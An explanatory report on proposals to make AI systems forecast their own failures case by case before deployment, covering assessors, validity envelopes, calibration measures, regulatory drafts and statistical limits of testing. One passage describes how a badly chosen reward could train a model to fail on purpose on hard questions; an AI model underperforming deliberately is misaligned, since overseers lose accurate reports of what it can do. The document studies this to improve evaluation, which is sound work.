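# Requiring AI systems to forecast their own failures, case by case, before they may be deployed

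## The proposed requirement and where it came from

Failure forecasting means estimating how likely an AI system is to fail on a particular case, or instance, such as a question put to a chatbot, a scan sent to a diagnostic program or a task given to a software agent. A failure is an outcome that falls short of a standard written down in advance, such as a wrong answer or an unsafe action. Since 2022, a group of AI evaluation researchers, several of them in Valencia and Cambridge, have argued that every deployed system should come with a failure predictor, which makes this estimate for each instance. A law based on this idea would allow a system to be deployed only if it had a tested predictor.

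The proposed requirement grew out of a complaint about how developers report reliability. They usually give an average, such as the system answering 95% of test questions correctly. An average helps somebody choose between two products, but it does very little for somebody who wants to know whether the system will get their particular question wrong. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) argued that aggregate metrics, along with poor access to test results, limit what anyone can understand about AI systems.

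*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 journal article by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, illustrates the gap with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, which all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. Whether A succeeds depends on how winding the road is, and whether B succeeds depends on how foggy it is, so a passenger can check the map or look out of the window before deciding whether to set off. For C and D, the passenger needs to know both. The failures of E and F don't follow any simple combination of the two, and may have no pattern at all. Few people would choose F for a foggy mountain road, even though its average success rate is the same as the others'.

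The six cars are invented, and the example favors the argument because somebody has already found the two features that matter. Much of the case for a legal requirement depends on whether real systems are more like A or more like F, which is an empirical question.

### From the assessor to the validity envelope

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) first made the proposal in *Training on the Test Set*, a paper in the "Blue Sky" track for speculative ideas at the 2022 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They pointed out that evaluators collect thousands of individual results, reduce them to one score and discard the detail. They suggested using the detail to train a second model, the assessor, written R̂(r | π, μ), which estimates the probability of result r given a system with profile π and a situation μ. They end their abstract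 by proposing "accompanying every deployed AI system with its own assessor". In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) later defined the assessor as an external and "ideally independent" system. This independence matters a good deal once a regulator has to rely on the assessor's forecasts.

Many of the same people then widened the idea into a research programme. The preprint *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out the programme, and Zhou and colleagues published the journal version in 2026. The programme's central claim is that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. Nobody can verify that a general-purpose system, such as a large language model, is right on every input, and an average score doesn't show which inputs it will get right, so the programme aims to predict success case by case. A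 delivery robot that often fails can still be useful if its owner knows in advance which deliveries it will complete.

That known region is called the validity envelope, the conditions under which operation is predicted to be valid. Formally, it is the largest part of the whole range of cases on which average success is at least ω and average forecasting error is at most σ, where ω and σ are the lowest success and the largest error that the user will accept. One can measure the error with the Brier score, the mean of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 if the system succeeded and 0 if it failed. For car A, with ω at 99%, the envelope would be some set of fairly straight roads.

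Both numbers are needed. With ω alone, a provider could mark out a region where success is high on average without knowing which journeys inside it will fail. A region where every journey is certain to fail would qualify under σ alone.

Two features of the mathematics complicate drafting a rule. First, some forecasting error remains however good the predictor is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a biased coin that lands heads seven times in ten. The best possible forecast is 0.7, which still earns a Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² plus 0.3 × 0.7²), where a perfect score is 0. Second, they define unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor in a given family can reach on a limited budget. Car C, for example, is hard to predict with one feature and easy with two. A provider who reports that nobody can forecast its system's failures may therefore have shown only that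 its own predictor was too limited, so a rule would have to state how hard the provider must try.

All of this is research. Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors did not draft a statute, and Zhou and colleagues list "how should this be regulated?" among their open questions.

### Four strengths of the requirement

"Every system needs a failure predictor" could mean several things in a statute, and they differ greatly in what they would cost a provider.

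The mildest version requires developers to publish known weak areas. For example, the maker of car B writes in the manual that the car performs badly in fog. The maker has to test the car before release, but no computation is needed afterwards, and the owner has to decide whether a mist is thick enough to count as fog.

A stricter rule would make the provider show a forecast with each output. A self-driving car, for example, might show its passenger an 8% chance that it will not complete the journey safely. The provider would need a working predictor running all the time, but the rule would not require the passenger or anyone else to act on the forecasts.

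A still stricter version requires the system to refuse a case or hand it over to a person when the forecast risk of failure rises above a stated level. Forecasting mistakes can then do harm in either direction, since a needless refusal denies someone a service and a missed failure is not stopped.

The milder versions would require only that a predictor exist. Under the full requirement, the authority also withholds market approval until the predictor has passed a test on cases that its makers did not use to build it. Somebody has to set the pass mark, hold the test cases and run the test.

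### Whether anyone has proposed it as law

No legislature, regulator or standards body appears to have proposed the full requirement, though this is hard to confirm across every parliament and technical committee. Several documents include parts of it.

The nearest regulatory text seems to come from aviation. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of a concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance, not law. Under objective EXP-04, the applicant should design a system able to deliver "an indication of the level of confidence" in its output. EXP-07 calls for a monitor that checks whether this confidence stays within a specified operational level. Under EXP-18, training and instructions for users should include procedures for handling the monitor's results. Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time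 to correct them. Together, these objectives amount to a forecast with each output and a good part of a duty to act on it. However, EXP-04 does not set a minimum standard for how closely the stated confidence must track actual failures.

EASA has since moved towards binding rules. According to *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech civil aviation authority, EASA opened a consultation on 10 November 2025 on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. The specifications respond to the AI Act, the European Union's general AI law of 2024. In a 2026 summary of its framework, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". That domain is a set of conditions, so it is closer to the validity envelope than to a forecast for a single flight.

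Assessors outside aviation have treated such forecasts as optional. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for people who audit AI applications, lists uncertainty estimation as a risk area but adds that self-estimation is "not required for all application areas". The auditor first asks how much the application needs self-estimation and how good the estimates must be. The catalogue also warns that neural networks often report high confidence in plainly wrong answers, which is a reason to test the forecasts as well as display them.

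Among academics, Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, come closest to proposing a mandate, though by a different route. They want uncertainty estimation to be "a required component for deploying models in the real world", and argue that it would help providers meet the AI Act's duties on accuracy, transparency and human oversight. The model would estimate its own uncertainty, with no outside assessor. The dilemma in the title arises from the extra computation this can require. A common method trains five copies of a network and compares their answers, which could push a model over the 10²⁵-operation threshold at which the Act imposes heavier duties. A developer might then avoid the safety measure to stay under the threshold.

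The more recent *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends a "Validity Case", in which providers supply evidence of what a system can do and where its limits lie, deployers justify using it in their own setting, and a designated examiner checks whether the evidence supports the claimed use. Reliance on the system may go no further than the evidence warrants. This is a demanding form of the duty to publish weak areas, but it does not require numerical forecasts for individual cases.

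### What the numbers mean

An invented example introduces the measures needed to discuss pass marks. A system handles 10,000 cases and fails on 500, so its average accuracy is 95%. A failure predictor gives each case a forecast and flags those above a threshold. It flags 1,500 cases, including 400 of the 500 failures.

| | System fails | System succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
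| Not flagged | 100 | 8,400 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles normally because the predictor did not flag them, here 8,500 in 10,000, or 85%. The residual failure rate is the share of those unflagged cases on which the system still fails, here 100 in 8,500, or about 1.2%, down from 5% without the predictor. The predictor also raises 1,100 false alarms. About 27% of its 1,500 flags are correct, compared with about 5% if the same number of cases were flagged at random.

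A predictor is well calibrated if its forecasts match how often failures occur. For example, about 10% of the cases to which it gives a 10% chance of failure should fail. Suppose the predictor in the example issued just two forecasts, 27% for every flagged case and 1.2% for every other. It would be almost perfectly calibrated on these cases. A predictor that gave every case 5% would be too, but it would be useless because it doesn't distinguish between cases.

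The useless predictor lacks discrimination, the ability to rank failures above successes. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor with two forecasts scores about 0.84, and the one that gives every case 5% scores 0.5.

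Accuracy, the measure most people would use, is badly misleading here. The predictor in the table is right about 8,800 of 10,000 cases, because it flagged 400 failures and let 8,400 successes pass. A predictor that never flagged anything would be right about 9,500. A law that required "90% accurate" failure prediction would therefore reject the useful predictor and approve one that catches no failures.

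A good catch rate also doesn't guarantee a safe system. Zhou and colleagues tested a small assessor on four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as they reformatted messy data. The assessor rejected every instance to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% without the assessor to 69.2% on the instances it let through. That still left a failure rate of about 31%, which is too high for use in a hospital.

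### Why its supporters want it, and what they concede

Zhou and colleagues give several reasons for wanting to predict when AI systems will fail, and three of them bear directly on law. One is trust. Although people who ride in a self-driving car will never understand its software, they can learn that the car handles rain but not fog, and rely on it accordingly. Without such knowledge, they will trust it too much or too little.

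The strongest reason for the requirement is human oversight. Many rules and company policies put a person in charge of an AI system and expect that person to step in when things get difficult. That only works if the person can see the difficulty coming early enough to act. Otherwise, oversight provides what Zhou and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier critics, call a "false sense of security". People seem to be bad at predicting these difficulties unaided. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini in which people's predictions of how OpenAI's GPT-4 would perform were only marginally better than chance. This finding supports giving the overseer a forecast, but it doesn't show whether the overseer will use it well.

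The liability argument depends on foreseeability. Courts tend to hold somebody responsible for harm when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk, and with AI it is often unclear what anyone could have foreseen. Zhou and colleagues would apply a demanding standard, asking whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, whatever the designers themselves expected. If a cheap assessor would have flagged the foggy mountain trip, the provider is in a weak position if it never built one, and perhaps also if it built one and ignored it.

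Despite these reasons, the supporters themselves concede that "a model that always fails is fully predictable". They give the example of a program that sorts consumer complaints into five departments. If it sends every complaint to a wrong department, its accuracy is zero, but a predictor that forecasts failure each time is always right. A pass mark for the predictor alone would let this program onto the market. A limit on the residual failure rate would not stop it either, because every case is flagged and that rate counts only failures in unflagged cases. A minimum for coverage would stop it, because its coverage is zero. Any workable rule therefore has to set a minimum for coverage as well as a maximum for failures.

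In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which software agents solve navigation tasks like those psychologists set for animals, an entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru, but its successes were much harder to predict. Zhou and colleagues say that Juohmaru could be the better choice on a plot of accuracy against predictability. For a regulator, Juohmaru may well be the safer agent to approve if a competent person takes over the tasks it predictably cannot do, but its predictability is worth much less if nobody does.

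## How a failure predictor is built

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of a drug, and the law requires a forecast of whether the answer will be wrong. The forecast could come from the chatbot itself, measurements taken inside it, a check on whether the question is unusual, or a separate model trained on the chatbot's past results. These sources differ considerably in cost, reliability and the access they require, and a regulator might not choose the one most convenient for the provider.

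### Forecasts from the system's own output

The simplest method, which any user can try, is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. The numbers it gives tend to be too high and to vary too little. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that, in practice, models state only a handful of different confidence values. If nearly every answer comes with "95%", no threshold can separate the doubtful doses from the safe ones.

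A second method uses probabilities that the model already computes. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability before picking one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. A variant called P(True) shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct and takes the probability of "yes". Both need access to the probabilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) points out that not every provider releases them in full. It adds that when a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning largely fixes the probabilities of the final answer, so a high probability may be little evidence that the reasoning was sound. Free-form answers cause a different problem, because the model divides the probability among different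 wordings of the same answer, such as "400 mg", "It's 400 mg" and "The maximum is 400 mg".

Repeated sampling measures confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. The user asks the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 answers give 400 mg, the forecast is a 30% chance of failure. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The method needs no special access, but 50 answers cost about 50 times as much as one. It also misses errors the model makes consistently, since a chatbot that has learned the wrong dose may give it in all 50 answers.

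### Activations and unfamiliar input

As a language model reads a question, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations after the model had read the question but before it produced the first word of its answer. The probes predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence and better than predictors with no access to the models' internals. They also generalized to other sets of knowledge questions.

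Failures are harder to predict in mathematics. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier type of probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.7 on school mathematics problems. The paper's own probes, trained directly on labeled successes and failures, did better, but they became less accurate when the model reasoned at length. Raising the reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, from low to high increased its success rate on mathematics from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A more complex probe reached 0.76 at the high setting. The drop may be because a measurement taken before the reasoning starts cannot detect errors the model makes later.

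A detector of unfamiliar input only measures how far a case lies from the system's training or test cases. Developers can build one without a record of past failures. It works best when the system has a narrow job. For example, a detector for a program that reads chest X-rays should flag a picture of a knee. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of failure, since the program may misread an ordinary chest X-ray and a chatbot may answer a strange question well. It is also hard to decide what counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Such a detector is therefore more useful alongside another predictor than in place of one.

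| Source of the forecast | Access needed | Extra cost per case | Ready before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ordinary use | A short reply | Possible |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Very little once the system has answered | Usually not |
| Agreement among answers | Ordinary use | Many full answers | No |
| Activations | The model's internals | Very little | Yes |
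| Unfamiliar-input detector | The input and a sample of earlier cases | Little | Yes |
| Assessor | Graded results, often thousands | Little if the assessor is small | Possible |

### Training an assessor step by step

The builder of an assessor first runs the system on cases that were not in its training data. Systems often do better on cases they were trained on, so results from those cases would make the assessor overestimate how often the system succeeds.

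Next, the builder grades each result as a success or a failure. If the output is a date or a multiple-choice letter, a computer can compare it with the correct answer. For longer answers, *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used another language model as the judge and gave it the correct answers.

The builder then describes each case with numbers called features. A feature can be as simple as whether the text contains a digit. An embedding captures more: another model converts the text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) found that OpenAI's embeddings gave better forecasts than simpler word-based features on cases like those in training. Other builders describe a case by its demands, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires.

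The builder then fits a classifier to the features and grades. Pacchiardi and colleagues choose the classifier h that minimizes the sum of ℓ(h(f(pᵢ)), zᵢ). Here pᵢ is the text of case i, f(pᵢ) its features, zᵢ its grade (1 for success, 0 for failure) and ℓ a penalty that grows as the forecast gets further from the grade. They split the graded cases into three separate sets, one for fitting the classifier, one for choosing its settings and one for testing it.

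The forecasts may still be systematically too high or too low, so the builder corrects them on further held-out cases. If cases with a 20% forecast actually fail 30% of the time, the correction turns 20% into 30%. Xiao and colleagues trained an assessor on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and tested it on trivia questions. Its AUROC there was 0.896, but its calibration error, the average gap between forecast and actual success rates, was 10.5 percentage points. Correcting it with only 5% of the trivia data cut the error to 3.1 points and left the AUROC unchanged, because the correction kept the cases in the same order. The builder can later use similar held-out cases to set a flagging threshold with a statistical guarantee.

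Finally, the builder freezes the assessor together with the version of the system it describes. An updated chatbot may fail on different questions, and the old assessor was built without data on those failures. Each update therefore means grading many new answers. Xiao and colleagues used nearly 10,000 graded answers to train an assessor for one model and about 3,500 to test it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to predict a new model's failures without testing it on a full set of cases. They trained a general assessor on the results of many earlier models, then described each new model by which of a small set of reference cases it got right. On familiar kinds of cases, this worked about as well as building a new assessor from the new model's full results, and picking the reference cases at random worked as well as the more elaborate selection methods they tried. On unfamiliar kinds, all their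 assessors performed much worse. A regulator who let providers use this method for updates would need to check that users' cases still resembled the tested ones.

### Before or after the answer

Zhou and colleagues call a predictor anticipative if it runs before the system answers and reactive if it also sees the answer. An anticipative predictor can save the computation a useless answer would take, and it can stop a software agent from starting a task it is likely to fail. A reactive predictor has more information, but it has to run after the output is produced and before it is used. That is easy enough with a chatbot's draft reply, but if an agent deletes files as it works, the forecast comes too late to prevent the deletion.

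A predictor can work much better when it sees the model's attempted answer. Moran and Whiting built deliberately simple classifiers to predict whether Llama 3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, would solve scientific programming problems. A classifier that used the question and the model's reasoning about its own chances scored an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. One that used the question and the attempted solution scored 0.86. But on a general knowledge test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the same change lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.66.

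Xiao and colleagues distinguished two reasons why seeing the system's answer helps an assessor. Showing which multiple-choice option the system had picked raised accuracy by 4 percentage points for an assessor trained on one model's results and by 7 for one trained on eight models' results. They attribute this to the assessor's own knowledge of the subject, which lets it identify wrong answers. Showing the full response helped further, because the phrasing also carries clues. The benefit from subject knowledge probably shrinks when the assessor is weaker in the subject than the system, which is likely if a cheap assessor has to check the best model on the market.

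### The GPT-3 experiment of 2022

In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of an assessor on language models. They collected results from four sizes of GPT-3 and 22 Google models on data wrangling, or reformatting messy data. A typical task is to turn "Jul 2nd, 2019" and a time zone into a standard date and time. An output counted as a success only if it matched the target exactly.

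They described each piece of text by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained a dot or started with a digit. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. They trained it on about 194,000 results and tested it on 38,000. No case appeared in both sets, even with a different model answering, because the assessor could then have scored well by memorizing which dates were difficult.

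For comparison, they used the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own output. On the GPT-3 test cases the two came out as follows.

| | Assessor | GPT-3's self-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.916 | 0.929 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.135 | 0.110 |
| Part of the Brier score due to poor calibration | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Remainder | 0.111 | 0.105 |

Both were far better than forecasting GPT-3's average accuracy of 60.4% for every case, which would have given a Brier score of about 0.24. The self-estimate was slightly better than the assessor, but roughly three-quarters of the difference in Brier score came from calibration, which is the easier part to correct. The 2022 paper suggests isotonic regression, which adjusts the forecasts to match observed frequencies while keeping the cases in the same order.

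The self-estimate took more computing than the assessor because GPT-3 had to produce an answer first, so rejecting that answer saved no computing. The assessor needed about 1,450 simple comparisons per case, whereas the largest GPT-3 had to run through 175 billion parameters. The 1% rejection rule described earlier turned away 5,340 cases, which saved about a fifth of the computing. It avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The other 6,004 failures got through because a 1% threshold rejects only the cases most likely to fail.

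The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its features suit one narrow kind of task, and its GPT-3 models came before the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training tends to degrade the self-estimates that did so well in 2022.

### What post-training does to calibration

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and, more recently, solve mathematics and programming problems correctly. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. With the chat format, post-training raised average accuracy from about 68% to 73%, but it also raised average calibration error from about 6 percentage points to 22. In the smallest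 Gemma 3 model tested, the error rose from 6 points to 42.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Training a base model penalizes probabilities that don't match the text. If the model puts 70% on answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering them reduces the penalty, so training tends to close the gap. Training for a reward doesn't necessarily close it. They tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base version and one tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one further trained on people's preferences between answers, which was badly overconfident.

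Rewards for correctness have a similar effect. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing can only help. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, through this kind of training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence scores became so similar that they barely distinguished one case from another. Most benchmarks score answers the same way, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), so developers who compete on them have little reason to discourage guessing.

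In a chat, a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers to models, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average for the model's "own" answers, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

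Step-by-step reasoning can also distort calibration, sometimes toward underconfidence. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers to each problem was almost always right, but often led by only a small margin. Agreement among the answers therefore understated how reliable the most common answer was.

Developers can undo some of the damage. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a training method that improved calibration without reducing accuracy, though *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing fixes did reduce it. The more recent *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reserves two special tokens, treats their relative probability as the model's confidence and trains that number directly. Both accuracy and calibration improved in mathematics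 and programming. So a provider probably can't argue that a capable model has to be poorly calibrated. But each new round of post-training can change the self-estimates, so somebody has to test them again.

### Self-report or a separate predictor

Zhou and colleagues favor a separate predictor over having the system forecast its own failures. One reason is the cost of running the system. Another is that the system has access only to its own training data, while a separate predictor can also use other systems' results. They also warn that training one model both to answer and to forecast creates conflicting goals.

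Rewarding a model for both correct answers and accurate confidence can put the two goals in conflict. In an invented example, a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts three times the squared error of the stated confidence. The model has a 30% chance of getting a particular question right. If it tries and states 30%, it scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.21, or −0.33, on average. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, it scores 0. Training under this rule would therefore reward deliberate failure on hard questions. If the developer subtracts the squared error only once, the honest attempt averages 0.3 − 0.21, or 0.09, which is better than failing deliberately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions under which a reward doesn't encourage deliberate failure. Whether the conflict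 arises depends on the scoring rule, but a regulator who sees only the finished model can't easily tell which rule the developer used.

Self-report could have a decisive advantage because it could draw on information that exists only inside the system. Xiao and colleagues looked for this advantage and didn't find it. They trained two large open models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to forecast from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's forecasts about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's forecasts about Llama 78.2%. A much smaller assessor, trained on the results of eight models and shown the answers, achieved an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.58 for Llama's own P(True) estimates. At a residual failure rate of 5%, the assessor allowed 30% more coverage. The margin depends heavily on the model, however. For Qwen3-32B, the assessor scored 0.877 and the model's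 own estimate 0.861.

Moran and Whiting reached a similar result with 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could solve a given problem, then looked at pairs where one said yes and the other no. After accounting for the models' overall accuracy, the model that said yes was hardly more likely to succeed than the one that said no. The predictions seemed to reflect a rough estimate of difficulty that the models shared, and little about each model's particular weaknesses. Mathematics appeared to be an exception because reasoning models solved the problem when asked whether they could. Such a forecast is usable, but producing it can take as much computation as answering the question.

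These results are evidence against relying on what models report about themselves, but the probes suggest that the information does exist inside the models. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes predicted a model's success better than the question's length, its vocabulary, or its difficulty for human students did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adds evidence from text that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did.

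For a legal requirement, the best forecasts may therefore come from someone other than the system, using information from the system itself. An outside examiner could train a probe on the system's activations, if the provider gave access to them, or feed the system's stated confidence into an assessor as one feature among many. The assessor would then learn from the graded results how much to discount that confidence.

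## How a failure predictor would be tested before and after release

An examiner has to check a predictor's forecasts in groups, for example by collecting a few hundred cases with forecasts near 8% and counting the failures, because a single case reveals too little. Suppose the predictor gives the pharmacist's dose question an 8% chance of a wrong answer. If the chatbot answers correctly, that result is consistent with a forecast of 8%, but also with 1% or 40%. A wrong answer wouldn't refute the forecast either, since events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve.

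Somebody has to choose which cases to count together. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data can show the average outcome in a large enough group, and can prove a predictor wrong if its average forecast for that group is far off. But each case belongs to many groups. The pharmacist's question is about a drug, is short and comes from a professional, and the chatbot may fail on 2% of one of those groups and 15% of another. If the examiner narrows the group to questions that match the pharmacist's in every respect, only one is left, which is too few to test the forecast. So a predictor can only be valid for the particular groups chosen.

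Asking the chatbot the same question 100 times doesn't solve this. It shows how much the chatbot's answers vary, but a program that always gives the same output for the same scan will fail on that scan every time or never. The 8% then reflects the predictor's incomplete information about the case.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the forecasts are exactly right. They treat calibration as how well a given set of checks can distinguish the two. This is useful for choosing groups, because a predictor that passes a check on all cases together may fail one on drug questions. A pass therefore means little until the rule lists the checks.

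### Why no test can vouch for each individual case

A legislator might want a stronger guarantee, that the predictor is reliable in every single case. Several theorems show that no test can establish this without assumptions about the data. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that, except under trivially loose standards, nobody can correctly decide from a finite set of results whether an ordinary forecaster is calibrated for each individual. The proof applies where the same case almost never occurs twice, as with scans, car journeys and most questions.

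If each case occurs only once, test results look the same for a system that has a 5% chance of failing on every case and one that is certain to fail on 5% of cases, scattered without any pattern, and certain to succeed on the rest.

In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) considered a weaker demand, an interval such as "between 3% and 7%" that contains the true probability for 95% of cases, whatever pattern the data follow. The examiner cannot make such intervals narrow by collecting more results. For the system with a 5% chance of failing on every case, Barber's formula gives an average width of at least 50 percentage points.

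*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as by 10 to 15 mmHg. Existing methods can guarantee that 95% of these ranges are correct on average across patients, but the ranges could still all be wrong for patients under 25 if enough of those for older patients are right. Guaranteeing 95% for each patient, with no assumptions about how the data are distributed, would require ranges that are infinitely wide on average.

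One compromise is to require that 95% of statements be true for every possible group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. This turned out to be hardly better than requiring 99.5% for all patients together. The stricter requirement does protect the groups, because even if all the false statements concern one tenth of the patients, 95% of the statements about that tenth are still true, but it would make the ranges very wide.

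A guarantee is still possible for a limited set of groups, such as patients similar to the current one, so a rule can require results for groups it names in advance. But a provider can't honestly tell a user that a test has confirmed the forecast for their own case.

### Why one score is not enough

The 10,000-case example, in which the system fails 500 times, shows how each common measure can mislead. When failures are rare, almost any low forecast gets a good Brier score. The predictor that gives every case a 5% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated but useless, and its Brier score of 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95² plus 0.95 × 0.05²) looks excellent. The useful predictor, which forecasts either 27% or 1.2%, scores about 0.039, only 17% lower.

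AUROC distinguishes the useful predictor from the useless one, but it depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the useful predictor divided all its forecasts by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.84, but with a flagging threshold of 10% it would flag nothing and miss all 500 failures.

The residual failure rate avoids that problem, but a predictor can bring it to zero by flagging everything.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) sets out five requirements for a score that sums up performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the Brier score and the most common combined measure each fail at least two of them. The paper proposes a new score for comparing methods in research, but evaluates an actual application at its chosen threshold. A law should also test a failure predictor at its chosen threshold, because that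 is the only one that affects users.

A regulator has to set the acceptable error rate before approving a failure predictor. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with simple failure predictors and measured how many questions each pair could accept while keeping errors below 20%, 10% or 5%. The pairs ranked differently at different limits. With limits stricter than 5%, the share of accepted questions fell to nearly zero for every pair.

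### A combined test

These weaknesses suggest that the test should set a maximum residual failure rate and, as the complaint-sorting program showed, a minimum level of coverage. It should also check calibration within bands, such as all cases with forecasts between 5% and 10%. Results should be reported for named subgroups, because a good average can hide a group that the system serves badly.

With invented pass marks, the example comes out as follows. The bounds are one-sided with 95% confidence.

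| Requirement | Invented pass mark | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rate | Upper bound of 1.5% or less | 1.2%, upper bound 1.4%: pass |
| Coverage | Lower bound of 80% or more | 85%, lower bound 84.4%: pass |
| Calibration in each band | Actual rate within a fifth of the forecast | 26.7% against 27%, and 1.18% against 1.2%: pass |
| Named subgroups | A ceiling and a floor for each group | Unknown until the examiner divides the cases |

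The calibration margin is relative because a fixed margin would be too loose for low forecasts. A margin of two percentage points would let cases with a 1% forecast fail 3% of the time. Calibration matters most when people see the forecast or when different users set their own thresholds. If the system refuses every flagged case, the ceiling and the floor matter more than calibration.

Each subgroup needs a minimum coverage as well as a limit on residual failures. Otherwise, a provider whose diagnostic program performs poorly on patients under 25 could flag all of them, report no residual failures in that group and leave young patients without the service.

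The two main parts of the test are a maximum error rate on accepted cases and a minimum share of cases accepted. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives a method that certifies both with a stated overall confidence, or returns "INFEASIBLE" if no threshold satisfies both. A legal test also needs this outcome, because some systems have no threshold that is both safe enough and useful enough.

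Whether a predictor can meet both the failure ceiling and the coverage floor depends partly on the system. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases a predictor must refuse. If the system fails at rate μ and the ceiling on failures among accepted cases is α, the share is at least (μ − α)/(1 − α). For a system that fails 5% of the time with a ceiling of 1%, that is about 4%. A 72-billion-parameter model that extracted names from text had an average error of 24%, so with a ceiling of 10% even a perfect predictor would have to refuse 15.6% of the texts. An examiner can calculate this share before testing any predictor and reject a proposal that cannot meet the coverage floor.

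### How many cases a claim needs

The upper bound in the table accounts for chance. The example has 100 failures in 8,500 unflagged cases, or 1.18%, but another sample of the same size might have had 85 or 115. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the highest true rate that would produce 100 or fewer failures in at least 5% of such samples, here about 1.4%. The predictor would therefore pass if the ceiling were 1.5% but fail if it were 1.3%, even though the observed rate is below 1.3%.

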